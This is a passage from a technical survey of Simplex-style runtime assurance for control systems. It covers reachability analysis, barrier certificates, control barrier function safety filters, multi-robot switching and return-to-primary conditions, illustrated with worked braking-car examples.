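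Both are weaker in how they treat measurements. NASA's test of M uses the true values of the variables. Desai and colleagues allow their state estimators a bounded error, but their switching test has no term for it. If the car's sensor may overstate the gap by half a metre, the designer has to add half a metre to the required gap by hand, plus a further allowance for errors in the measured speed.

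### Several modules at once

A drone has more than one component that nobody can verify, so Desai and colleagues divided their drone's software into three modules. The first makes sure the planned route avoids obstacles, the second keeps the drone close to that route, and the third makes sure the battery lasts until landing. Each has its own primary controller, backup controller and decision module.

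By the second theorem, if each module meets the conditions by itself, all the modules' invariants hold together in the combined system. The modules must not share processes, and no two may write to the same output, although they may read the same inputs. The proof is short because each module's conditions must already hold whatever the rest of the system does. Adding other modules only restricts what the rest of the system can do, so it cannot break a module's guarantee.

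The designer has to establish that the separate guarantees together imply the intended one, because the theorem does not prove this. For example, keeping a drone near a collision-free route prevents collisions only if the drone's maximum distance from the route is less than the clearance between the route and the obstacles.

NASA's rule has no counterpart for several modules. Slagel and colleagues mention systems with several pairs of primary and backup controllers as future work and note that these would require a model of concurrent processes, which the seven statements of their language do not provide.

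Proving each module against everything the others might do can also require larger safety margins. Suppose a second module steers the car, and the brake achieves 5 metres per second squared with the wheels straight but only 4 during a hard turn. The two modules write to different outputs, so the theorem allows the combination. But the braking module's proof must now assume the weaker brake at all times, which raises the required gap at 10 metres per second from 12.86 to 15.56 metres. The designer could avoid this by making the steering module switch to a backup that straightens the wheels whenever the braking module switches. Desai and colleagues recognise the need for such coordinated switching but leave it to future work.

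## Computing recoverable states by reachability analysis

NASA's rule and SOTER's theorem both require the engineer to know a set of recoverable states. The braking car has a simple formula for this set, but most plants do not. For a robot following a winding path, a left turn may be harmless on one bend and unrecoverable on the next. Engineers have to compute the set for such a plant numerically.

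Reachability analysis identifies recoverable states by computing reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the states that the plant can enter within a given time, under any allowed input or disturbance. The analysis follows a whole set of states at once, while a simulation follows one state at a time, so even a million simulations may miss the one that ends in a crash.

### Propagating a set of states

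The program starts with a set of states such as a box, which for the car would be a range of gaps combined with a range of speeds. At each short time step, it bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere the plant might be, and uses these bounds to build a new set that encloses every possible movement. Together, the sets form a tube around all the plant's possible paths. If the tube contains no unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period the tube covers.

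The tube is usually larger than the true reachable set. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) models plants as hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with jumps between modes. It notes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a model can reach a given state. Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. An oversized tube proves safety if it avoids every unsafe state, but the result is inconclusive if it touches one. An undersized tube cannot prove safety, because the reachable states it omits might be unsafe.

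Part of the excess comes from the time steps. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 10 metres. Suppose a crude program assumes that the car holds its speed throughout each step and slows down only at the end of it. With one-second steps, the program calculates a stopping distance of 15 metres. Half-second steps give 12.5 metres and quarter-second steps give 11.25. If the wall is 12 metres away, the program needs the quarter-second steps to prove that the car will stop in time.

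Shorter steps can also make the result worse. For example, when a weight bounces on a spring without friction, its state moves round a circle at a steady rate on a graph of position against velocity, in suitable units. If the starting state lies in a small upright square, the set of possible states after an eighth of a cycle is the same square turned by 45 degrees. A program that stores only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a box with sides 1.41 times as long. It then carries the whole box forward, including corners the weight cannot reach.

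After a full cycle, the true set has returned to its original position and size, but the sides of the program's box are 16 times as long, a growth called the wrapping effect. With sixteen steps per cycle instead of eight, they are 72 times as long, because the program encloses the set more often.

Other shapes reduce the wrapping effect. A zonotope, a shape built from line segments so that its opposite sides are parallel, can turn with the set and follows the weight on the spring exactly. But a nonlinear plant also bends the set, and a straight-edged shape has to be larger than a curved set to enclose it. Jäger and colleagues (2026) use Taylor models. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial, which describes how the later state depends on the starting state, and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial can bend with the set, so the wrapping effect is much weaker. Errors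 still build up over a long prediction because the program has to keep simplifying its sets.

### Forward and backward reachability

The tubes described so far run forward from the plant's possible starting states. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that lead to them. For example, suppose a car under full braking hits the wall at 10 metres per second. One second earlier it was travelling at 15 metres per second, 12.5 metres from the wall, and two seconds earlier at 20 metres per second, 30 metres away. Tracing every collision back this way gives all the states from which the backup fails. The remaining safe states form the recoverable set.

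Over-approximation is conservative in both forward and backward analysis. If the forward tube or the backward set is too large, the program rejects some states that are recoverable.

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation extends the backward calculation to plants with disturbances by treating the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game. Jäger and colleagues write that backward sets from this equation capture the exact shape of the boundary. But solvers usually store the solution on a grid, and with 100 points for each variable, a plant with two variables needs 10,000 points and a plant with six needs a trillion.

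### The two checks behind a switching decision

In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the decision module tests what would happen if the primary controller acted for one control interval and the backup acted from then on. Reachability analysis can check these two phases separately, and the first check normally has to cover every command the primary may issue.

If the module can read the primary's next command and hold it fixed until the next check, the first check only needs to cover that command. For the car at 10 metres per second with checks every half-second, a command to hold speed reduces the required gap from 17.35 metres to 15 metres.

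A method that needs less computation uses no tube for the first check. Mehmood and colleagues describe a common technique that shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state in one time step. Suppose the same car never exceeds 20 metres per second. Its spare distance, the gap minus the stopping distance, then shrinks by at most 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so a designer could require 2.8 metres of spare distance at every speed. At 10 metres per second, this raises the required gap from 11.41 to 12.8 metres. The decision module then has very little to compute, but it sometimes switches too early.

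The second check must hold for all future time, but a program can extend a tube for only a finite time. For the car, the tube can end when the car stops. For other plants, the program has to show either that the tube enters a set that the plant is known never to leave under the backup controller, or that the tube returns to states it has already covered. In the second case, the program has found a fixpoint, meaning that continuing the calculation would add no new states.

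### Computing the region before deployment

Jäger and colleagues do almost all of this work at design time. Their wheeled robot must stay within one metre of its path, as it would when delivering parcels along a pavement. The model's two state variables are the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The backup controller steers towards a point a short way ahead on the path. Its performance depends on the path's curvature, so the program divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges.

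The first stage uses contraction analysis to find a small region in which the backup certainly works on every bend. Contraction analysis shows that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. The matrix *J*(*x*) describes how a small displacement from state *x* changes, and the matrix Θ rescales the state variables. Wherever the symmetric part of Θ*J*(*x*)Θ⁻¹ is negative definite, every small displacement shrinks when measured in the rescaled variables, so trajectories converge. With *P* = ΘᵀΘ, the program searches for the largest ellipse *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ *c* in which this condition holds throughout.

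The program generates ten candidates for *P* by approximating the robot's motion with a linear model *A* at sample curvatures and solving *A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. For each candidate, it searches for the largest *c* it can verify. It checks the condition over the whole ellipse, not just at sample points, by using interval arithmetic on small boxes and halving any box that fails. A poor candidate gives a smaller ellipse but not a false proof, because the verification does not depend on how the program found *P*. A robot exactly on the path stays there under the backup controller, so all other trajectories in the ellipse converge to the path.

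The ellipse is much smaller than the recoverable set, so the second stage extends it. For each range of curvatures, the program starts with the whole state space as one cell and computes a Taylor-model tube over 3.5 seconds. It accepts the cell if the tube stays within a metre of the path and at some moment lies entirely inside the ellipse. Otherwise it halves the cell and repeats the test on each half, up to ten times. The accepted cells make up the certified region.

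Jäger and colleagues assessed 24 configurations of the backup, with different speeds and steering settings. One configuration took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so all 24 would take about 40 hours at that rate. A shortage of computing time at this stage does not endanger the robot, because any cell that the program has not certified stays outside the region, though the primary loses some freedom. During operation, the decision module only has to predict the next state and look it up, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average on the robot's computer.

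The module also estimates which path curvatures the robot may meet during a recovery and uses only the states that lie in the certified regions for all of them. On a gentle stretch, it can ignore sharp bends and allow the primary more room. Jäger and colleagues conclude that a robot starting in this overlap will recover even if the curvature changes on the way, but their tubes do not quite prove this because each assumes that the curvature stays within one narrow range. A robot that started in the overlap could leave the region for right-hand bends while the path bends left, and no tube would cover it if the path then turned right. A tube that let the curvature vary freely over the expected range would close this gap but would probably certify fewer states.

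The robot still stayed safe in simulation. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations on random paths whose curvature changed every one to four metres, and reversed the primary's steering for three seconds in each. The robot stayed within 98.2 centimetres of the path in every run. The simulations used the same equations that were used to compute the tubes, so they test the switching rules but not the accuracy of the model.

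In the simulations, a larger region also gave the primary more freedom. With a single backup, the module switched when the robot was on average 39 or 41 centimetres from the path, depending on the configuration. When it could choose between the two backups, the average rose to 44 centimetres, because the primary could continue as long as either backup could recover the robot. The more cautious region in Jäger and colleagues' 2025 paper contributed to a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, so after each switch the backup stayed in charge long after most of the danger had passed. They suggested that a larger region would let the primary stay active for longer.

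The number of variables is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. Ten halvings divide the robot's two-variable state space into at most 1,024 cells, or 32 along each axis if the halvings alternate between axes. With six variables, the same resolution would require about a billion cells. Even if each cell took no longer than before, the computation would take about 200 years instead of 100 minutes. Jäger and colleagues leave plants with more variables to future work.

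### Computing at each check

Real-time reachability calculates the tube while the plant is running, starting from its current state. It doesn't need to cover states the plant never visits or conditions that don't currently apply, so it can be less conservative than a region certified for every situation. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) applies it to Simplex to ensure that the plant never enters an unsafe state while keeping the primary in control as much as possible.

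A suitable algorithm can stop at any time and still give a valid answer. It first computes a coarse tube with long time steps, then repeats this with shorter steps until it proves safety or runs out of time. Suppose the backup would take over at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from the wall. The crude program described earlier would need three passes to prove safety, with steps of one second, half a second and a quarter of a second. If it had time for only two, the module would have to switch to the backup, even though the primary could safely have continued.

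Treating an unfinished proof as a failure is safe because the previous check already showed that the system can safely switch to the backup now. But the switch must happen on time, so the module must stop the calculation before its deadline. Jäger and colleagues consider this a major difficulty on small onboard computers, and note that tight reachability calculations for nonlinear plants are usually too slow to run during operation.

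Algorithms that keep improving their answer as they run do not by themselves guarantee when a useful result will be ready. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) adapts one so that a single factor sets both its precision and its maximum number of steps. The module can then choose a precision that fits the time left before the deadline. The smallest reported bound on running time is 32.861 milliseconds on an Infineon microprocessor. A car at 20 metres per second travels about 66 centimetres in that time, and the switching condition has to allow for this distance.

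Another precaution is to store the most recent backup trajectory that proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that calculate these trajectories during operation and can return to the stored one at any time. If the next calculation fails or finishes late, the plant follows the stored trajectory. The guarantee covers only the conditions assumed in the calculation. A trajectory calculated for one exact starting state and no disturbance does not account for a gust of wind, but a tube of reachable states can.

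Adding variables increases the computation less here than at design time, because the program follows one tube instead of filling the whole state space with cells. The computation still grows, because a Taylor model needs one polynomial for each state variable, and a polynomial of degree four has up to 15 terms in two variables but 1,001 in ten. If the plant is mixed monotone, a program can bound every trajectory that starts in a box by following two extreme ones together, which takes less computation. Researchers have used this property in a runtime assurance system for a pair of multirotors, modelled with ten variables, and tested it with hardware in the loop.

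Researchers have also applied real-time reachability to machines with learned controllers, proposing it in 2022 as the basis of a Simplex design for a one-tenth-scale autonomous car. *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* presents a later system, RusTReach, which uses reachable sets both to choose intermediate goals along a route and to check the actions of a learned navigation controller. Zheng and colleagues cite it as an example of a Simplex layer that can work with a learned controller and a symbolic planner.

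The same calculation can select a correction instead of triggering a switch. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor that can block, delay or insert commands and uses reachability analysis during operation to find a safe correction. In a case study on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, the monitor kept the system within its safety requirements despite unsafe commands and added little computing time.

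### Proofs on demand

Maderbacher and colleagues prove in advance that a small region is recoverable, and extend it only when the primary's action would take the plant outside it. They begin with a set of starting states and compute every state the plant can reach from there under the backup. If this computation reaches a fixpoint that contains no unsafe state, the fixpoint is a valid recoverable region. The region may be very small, because it contains only states that the plant visits under the backup from those starting states.

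In the simplest example, the plant has one variable, *x*, which must stay between −3 and 8. The initial region runs from −1 to 2. At *x* = 2, the primary issues a command that would raise *x* to 4, which is outside the region but not necessarily unsafe. The program calculates that the backup would keep *x* within its limits from there, so it extends the region to 4. The next time the primary issues the same command, the program does not need a new proof.

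For each extension, the program slightly enlarges the set of new states so that the proof also covers similar states. It then computes where the backup controller takes this set, one control cycle at a time. The proof succeeds when the resulting set lies within the known region or within sets from earlier cycles of the same calculation. It fails if the set contains an unsafe state. If neither happens within a fixed number of cycles, the program treats the new states as unsafe and the backup takes over. The program checks only the end of each cycle, but it cannot miss a brief violation mid-cycle because the model includes a monitor that stays in a failure mode once a violation occurs.

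Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on simulated laps of two Formula One circuits, Spielberg and Silverstone. The backup steered the car to the centre of the track and stopped it, while the primary followed a series of points along the track. The first lap required many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. The number of proofs did not fall to zero within the ten laps because the car never finished a lap exactly where it had started.

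The amount of enlargement affects how often the backup has to act. The table shows results over 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, with no region proved in advance.

| Enlargement | Successful extensions | Backup interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

Enlarging the set more makes each successful proof cover more states, so the program needs fewer proofs. But it also makes a proof more likely to fail, because the enlarged set may include an unsafe state that the car was not going to enter. Going from the smallest enlargement to the largest cut the number of extensions by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the number of interventions.

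On a desktop computer, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each on-demand proof took less than a second, and an ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds. Even half a second would be too long to wait on many real vehicles. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore propose a version in which the backup takes over immediately while another process attempts the proof. If the proof succeeds, the primary can use the new states next time. With a slow computer, the primary loses some time in control, but the car does not have to wait for the proof.

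The racing model is easier than a real car in that its speed can change instantly, so the car can stop without any braking distance. A model with realistic braking would need longer tubes and probably more proofs. With more variables, the primary would also be less likely to return to states that earlier proofs cover. The method avoids dividing the entire state space into cells, but it saves the most computation when the primary repeats similar movements.

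Extending the region cannot help when the primary keeps issuing commands that are actually unsafe. Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated two connected water tanks with a primary that kept the inflow too high. The program soon had no more states to add, but the backup still had to keep closing the valve to prevent an overflow, and control switched rapidly between the controllers while the tanks were nearly full.

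Sometimes the backup itself limits which states are recoverable. In the one-variable example, the backup does nothing when *x* is rising through 6, so *x* later exceeds its limit of 8. No reachability calculation can certify that state for this backup, although two commands to lower *x* would bring *x* back to 4. Maderbacher and colleagues let the program search for such short sequences of commands, verify them with reachability analysis and add them to the backup. In the example, this extends the recoverable region to 8.

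On the race tracks, they began with a backup that could only stop the car near the centre line and let the program build the rest. Simulating ten laps with these repairs took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. They recommend repairing the backup in a simulator before installing it on the real machine.

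## Deriving the switching condition from a barrier certificate

Unlike reachability analysis, a barrier certificate can show that states are recoverable without computing the plant's trajectories from them. It is a function *h* of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the backup is in control. For the braking car, the spare distance *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*B*) is such a function.

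### The conditions and why they suffice

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, give conditions of the following kind, here with the sign reversed to match the car:

1. *h* is zero or more at every starting state.
2. *h* is negative at every unsafe state.
3. Under the backup, *h* never decreases, whatever disturbances act on the plant.

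The first condition ensures that *h* starts at zero or above, and the third ensures that it never decreases, so *h* never becomes negative. The second condition requires *h* to be negative in every unsafe state, so the plant never reaches one. The proof does not require solving the equations of motion, because the third condition concerns only the rate at which *h* changes, which the chain rule gives directly.

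For the car, that rate is −*v*(1 + *a*/*B*) at acceleration *a*, so it is zero under full braking. Beyond the wall, *d* and *h* are both negative. The spare distance therefore meets all three conditions if the car starts in a recoverable state.

The third condition is stricter than it needs to be. A backup that braked gently while the wall was far away would let *h* fall without danger. A weaker condition requires only that *h* fall no faster than α(*h*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(*h*) = γ*h*, then *h* is at least *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*) after *t* seconds, so it never becomes negative if *h*(0) is nonnegative.

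Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a version that tests the rate only where *h* is zero, but this version can accept a false certificate. Suppose a plant has one variable *x*, which rises at 1 per second, and every positive *x* is unsafe. The function *h* = −*x*³ is negative exactly where *x* is positive. Its rate of change, −3*x*², is zero at *x* = 0, so it passes the test, yet the plant still crosses into the unsafe region. Mehmood and colleagues rule out such functions by requiring the gradient of *h* to be non-zero on the boundary. The car's certificate avoids the problem because it meets the stricter condition everywhere.

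### Searching for a certificate

A person can guess the certificate for the car, but for most plants a program has to search among polynomials of a chosen degree. Each candidate must satisfy inequalities over whole regions, and even deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Sum-of-squares optimisation instead checks an easier condition that guarantees a polynomial is never negative, namely that it equals a sum of squares, such as (*x* − *y*)² + *y*².

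A polynomial *p* is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as *p*(*x*) = *Z*(*x*)ᵀ*QZ*(*x*), where *Z* is a list of products of the variables and *Q* is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that *z*ᵀ*Qz* ≥ 0 for every vector *z*. Finding such a *Q* is a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

The program adds a multiplier to restrict a condition to part of the state space. Suppose the unsafe states are those where *g*(*x*) ≥ 0. The program looks for a sum of squares σ such that −*h* − ε − σ*g* is also a sum of squares, for some small positive ε. Wherever *g* ≥ 0, σ*g* is also nonnegative, so *h* is at most −ε. For the car, this kind of proof is a single equation, −*h* = *v*²/(2*B*) + (−*d*), where the first term is a square and the second is positive beyond the wall.

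The version that tests only the boundary multiplies the unknown certificate by an unknown multiplier, which makes the problem non-convex. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore fix one, search for the other, and swap. They tried this on a three-variable system in which a controller turns on when one variable grows too large and turns off when the state is close to zero again. They wanted to prove that this variable never exceeds 5 in absolute value under disturbances of up to 1. The first pass proved it only for disturbances up to 0.005, the second for 0.625 and the third for 1. This alternation can get stuck at a local optimum and miss the best certificate.

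A barrier certificate covers all future time. In another of their examples, the plant can start so close to an unstable equilibrium that it stays nearby for an arbitrarily long time before moving away. A reachability tube of finite length could not establish whether the plant was safe, but a polynomial certificate of degree four proved that it was.

*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out that a certificate is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so failing to find a polynomial one does not show that the plant is unsafe. The search may have failed because the degree was too low, or because the inequalities hold but the polynomials in them are not sums of squares. *PRoTECT* (2024) describes a tool that searches several degrees in parallel. For fixed degrees, the computation required grows polynomially with the number of variables, much more slowly than for a grid, but each increase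 in degree adds many unknown coefficients.

The plant's equations must also be polynomial, but those of a power network contain sines and cosines. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) removes these with an exact change of variables. Mehmood and colleagues replaced the equations of a similar network with a third-order approximation and did not bound its error, so their certificate is proven only for the approximation.

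### Looking one decision period ahead

The decision module needs more than a certificate for the backup to determine when to switch, because the primary may drive *h* below zero before the next check. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues addressed this with a test at every check, which computes the states the plant could reach within one decision period and verifies that the certificate covers them all.

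Barrier-based Simplex, the design by Damare and colleagues, avoids the reachability calculation. At each check, the module takes the primary's proposed command *u*, which the plant will receive for the whole period τ, and predicts *h* at the end of the period with a Taylor expansion:

*ĥ* = *h* + *h*′τ + *h*″τ²/2 + … + *h*⁽ⁿ⁾τⁿ/*n*!

The derivatives are those of *h* over time under the command *u*. By Taylor's theorem, the error of this prediction is at most

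λ = max |*h*⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| τⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)!

where the maximum runs over a box of admissible states, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The module switches to the backup if *ĥ* − λ ≤ 0. Since the bound holds only while the plant stays in the box, the module also switches if any variable is so close to a limit that it could cross it within one period.

The proof has a gap because Damare and colleagues treat *ĥ* − λ as a lower bound on *h* throughout the period, but it bounds *h* only at the end. A fast drone might cut across the corner of a forbidden zone and leave it before the next check. The car cannot do this, because its *h* never rises under a fixed command. For other plants, the module could replace *ĥ* with the lowest value of the Taylor polynomial over the period, since λ also bounds the error at every earlier moment.

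Their definition of a certificate also needs a small correction, because it requires *h* to be zero or more at every safe state, including unrecoverable ones, where the car's *h* is negative. The switching argument only needs *h* to be negative at the unsafe states.

### The bound on the braking car

The simplest bound for the car uses no derivatives in the prediction (*n* = 0) and subtracts the most *h* could fall before the next check. Under the primary, *h* falls at a rate of at most *v*(1 + *A*/*B*), and the speed is at most *v* + *A*τ by the next check, so *h* falls by at most (*v* + *A*τ)(1 + *A*/*B*)τ.

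With *v* = 10 metres per second, *A* = 2 and *B* = 5 metres per second squared, and a check every tenth of a second, this comes to 1.428 metres. The exact loss is slightly smaller, at 1.414 metres, because the bound uses the car's final speed for the whole period. The table compares four ways of calculating the loss.

| Method | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Present rate of fall times the period | 1.400 m | 7.00 m |
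| Exact loss | 1.414 m | 7.35 m |
| Highest rate in this period times the period | 1.428 m | 7.70 m |
| Highest rate at any speed up to 20 m/s times the period | 2.800 m | 14.00 m |

The first method is unsafe because it ignores the remainder. The last is what Damare and colleagues' formula gives with *n* = 0, since their λ covers the whole box of admissible states. With one derivative term, the prediction includes the present rate of fall, and the remainder adds only 1.4 centimetres at every speed, so the total is the exact 1.414 metres.

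For the car, the bound saves no computing time because the exact formula is just as quick. The bound is useful for plants that have no such formula and would otherwise need a reachability calculation. The 1.428-metre bound exceeds the exact value by only the distance this car loses when the decision period grows by a millisecond. If an exact calculation lengthened the period by more than that, it would lose more distance than it saved.

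Evaluating a polynomial also takes the same number of steps at every check, so engineers can easily show that it will finish on time. Jäger and colleagues agree that such tests need very little computation during operation, but note that they become conservative when the certificate covers too few states.

### Experiments on a microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own sources that can run with or without the main grid. The system had to keep the voltage from a solar installation within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The primary controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the backup was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage in proportion to the load. The decision module checked whether to switch every 3.2 milliseconds. The certificates had 41, 67 and 92 terms for microgrids with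 one, two and three power sources.

The test of how early the module switches used a primary controller designed to keep raising the voltage. In 100 runs with a fourth-order expansion, the module switched at 492.1 volts on average, 0.46 per cent below the limit of 494.4. The switch came after 127.4 checks on average. Without it, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 checks, only about three periods, or 9 milliseconds, later. The test covered only the solar installation connected to the main grid.

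The neural networks brought the voltage to its target faster than the backup did. The simplest network took 67.5 milliseconds, while the backup took 102.3, and the module never had to intervene in those runs. An attack algorithm then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would make the network issue an unrecoverable command. It found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in the three networks. All of them led to an unsafe voltage when the network ran alone, but none did when the module was active.

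The certificates came from a simpler model than the one in the simulator. The two models' voltages differed by 0.04 to 0.12 per cent on average, and the switching theorem does not account for this difference. Damare and colleagues also found λ with a general-purpose optimiser, which can settle on a local maximum and so give a λ that is too small. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to models with a known error bound and to plants with several modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges.

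### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier certificate is defined for a plant under one fixed controller, while a control barrier function does not assume a particular controller. It is a function *h* such that, in every state of the relevant region, the actuators can deliver at least one command under which *h* decreases no faster than α(*h*). A controller that always picks such a command keeps *h* from going negative.

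A safety filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the primary wants. In many plants, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so that *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. The condition on the command is then a linear inequality,

*L_f h*(*x*) + *L_g h*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

where *L_f h* is the rate at which *h* would change without any command, and *L_g h* is the effect of each unit of command. Minimising the squared distance from the desired command under this constraint is a quadratic programme, which solvers handle quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such constraints with performance goals in a single programme, with cars in mind.

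With α(*h*) = γ*h*, the car's filter allows any acceleration up to *B*(γ*h*/*v* − 1). The next table gives the limit at 10 metres per second when γ is 1 per second.

| Gap | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 14 m | 2 m/s² (full acceleration) |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 (steady speed) |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A decision module would not restrict the primary until the gap was about 11.4 metres and would then brake fully, whereas this filter begins to restrict the primary at 24 metres and tightens the restriction gradually. Raising γ to 5 per second delays the first restriction until the gap is 12.8 metres.

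If a designer used the gap *d* as *h*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the command to appear in the first derivative of *h*, and refer to higher-order barrier functions for cases where it does not.

Even the spare distance fails this requirement when the car is stationary, because its rate of change is zero for every acceleration. A filter that worked continuously would tighten the limit as soon as the car moved. But if the filter checks only every tenth of a second, a car standing 1 centimetre from the wall could accelerate fully and reach the wall at 0.2 metres per second by the next check. A sampled filter therefore needs a margin for the decision period, just as a decision module does.

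### Filtering compared with switching

Jäger and colleagues use a review of earlier work to argue for switching. They note that near the boundary of the recoverable set, small fluctuations in the state can turn a filter's constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jump and wears out the actuators. This is mainly a problem for filters that intervene late. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) construct a barrier function from a set that the plant can always stay within, and a single parameter controls how early the filter acts. Switching can also chatter if the module returns control too readily, as happened in Maderbacher and colleagues' water tank simulations.

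A filter's constraints can also conflict, leaving no permitted command. Suppose a lorry is following the car closely. The constraint for the wall may require braking at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the constraint for the lorry allows no more than 3. The quadratic programme then has no solution, so the designer has to decide in advance what the car should do. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for checking in advance whether such a programme has a solution throughout a region, but only for linear plants.

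A single constraint does not cause this problem if *h* is already a certificate for a backup that respects the actuator limits. The backup's command always satisfies the constraint, so the optimisation has at least one solution, and the plant can use that command if the solver fails. Switching also guarantees an available command when there are several requirements, because the backup always has one to issue. The conflict between the wall and lorry requirements still shrinks the recoverable set, but the engineer sees this at design time.

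Filters usually take more work to verify than switching. For switching, the engineer verifies one fixed controller and bounds what the primary can do in one period. For a filter, the engineer must find a function for which a suitable command exists in every relevant state, a task that Jäger and colleagues call an open problem for nonlinear plants with actuator limits. The filter's solver must also finish on time, which is hard to guarantee if the command enters the equations nonlinearly, because the optimisation may then not be convex. Switching tests need a time limit as well. Jäger and colleagues' module took 4.13 milliseconds at worst, about 150 times its average but less than a tenth of the control period.

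The extra proof effort for a filter lets the primary keep partial control near the boundary, where a switch would remove it entirely. When a convex quadratic programme is enough and there is only one constraint, as with the car, that effort is small and a filter is usually the better choice. The case for switching is strongest when the plant is nonlinear, there are several requirements and the controller runs on a small computer.

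### Switching conditions for several robots

When robots share a space, the safety of each depends on what its neighbours do. In the Distributed Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, every robot has its own primary controller, backup controller and decision module, and the robots do not share their planned commands. Each pair of neighbours has a control barrier function based on their distance apart and closing speed. If both can brake at a rate *ā*, the gap between them shrinks by *w*²/(4*ā*) before a closing speed of *w* falls to zero. The pair is recoverable if the gap exceeds the required separation by at least that distance.

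The constraint for a pair involves both robots' commands, so neither can satisfy it alone. Mehmood and colleagues split it in half. If the two must together reduce their closing speed by 6 metres per second every second, each contributes 3. The split guarantees the total without communication, but it rules out some safe combinations, such as 5 from one robot and 1 from the other. Within these limits, the backup chooses the command that raises the barrier functions fastest and gives more weight to the pairs closest to a violation.

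Each decision module calculates the fastest rate at which any of its barrier functions could fall under the worst commands, multiplies that rate by the decision period, and switches if the function's current value is below the product. The module uses only the rate in the current state, which leaves out the remainder, as Damare and colleagues point out. For the braking car, the same rule gives the unsafe 1.400 metres in the earlier table, and a car that just passed the test could hit the wall at 0.37 metres per second. With a check every half-second, it could hit the wall at almost 1.9 metres per second.

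In 50-second simulations, fifteen robots used a standard flocking rule as their primary controller and had to stay at least 2 units apart. Under the flocking rule alone, robots repeatedly came too close before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the decision modules, no robots came too close, the flock settled after about 18 seconds, and the backup controllers were in control for only 2.47 per cent of the time.

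The safety theorem also assumes that every robot can satisfy all its half-constraints at once. Suppose a robot stands still while one neighbour approaches from the left and another from the right, each with just enough distance left to be recoverable as a pair. The left-hand constraint requires the middle robot to accelerate to the right at its maximum rate, and the right-hand constraint requires the opposite, so it cannot satisfy both. If it stays still and the neighbours brake as hard as they can, each needs twice the distance that the pairwise calculation reserved. With the flock's braking limit of 5 units per second squared and neighbours approaching at 2 units per second, both end up 1.8 units from the middle robot instead of 2. To exclude such cases, the recoverable set would have to cover each robot together with all its neighbours, which involves many more variables than a pair.

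## Returning control to the primary controller

Once a switching condition has required the backup controller to take over, a return condition determines when it may hand control back to the primary. Designers claim that this return is safe, that repeated switching does not destabilise the plant, and that control eventually returns so that the machine can finish its task. Each claim needs its own proof, and safety is the easiest to prove.

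### Conditions for a safe return

Returning control is safe if the primary cannot drive the plant out of the recoverable set before the backup can act again. Desai and colleagues define a stricter region for this purpose, φ_safer, from which no sequence of commands can take the plant out of φ_safe within two decision periods. Their module takes control away only when that two-period guarantee fails, so the primary keeps control for at least one further period after each return.

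One decision period may be very short. If the designer makes φ_safer as large as the rule allows, the return condition is the reverse of the switching condition, and the module can switch back and forth at successive checks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a larger φ_safer and a shorter decision period give the primary more time in control but may cause more switching. They let the programmer choose both.

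Slagel and colleagues extended their original formula, which never required the backup to stop, with a second monitored condition N:

((?M; m_M(α)) ∪ (?¬M; m_N(β)))*

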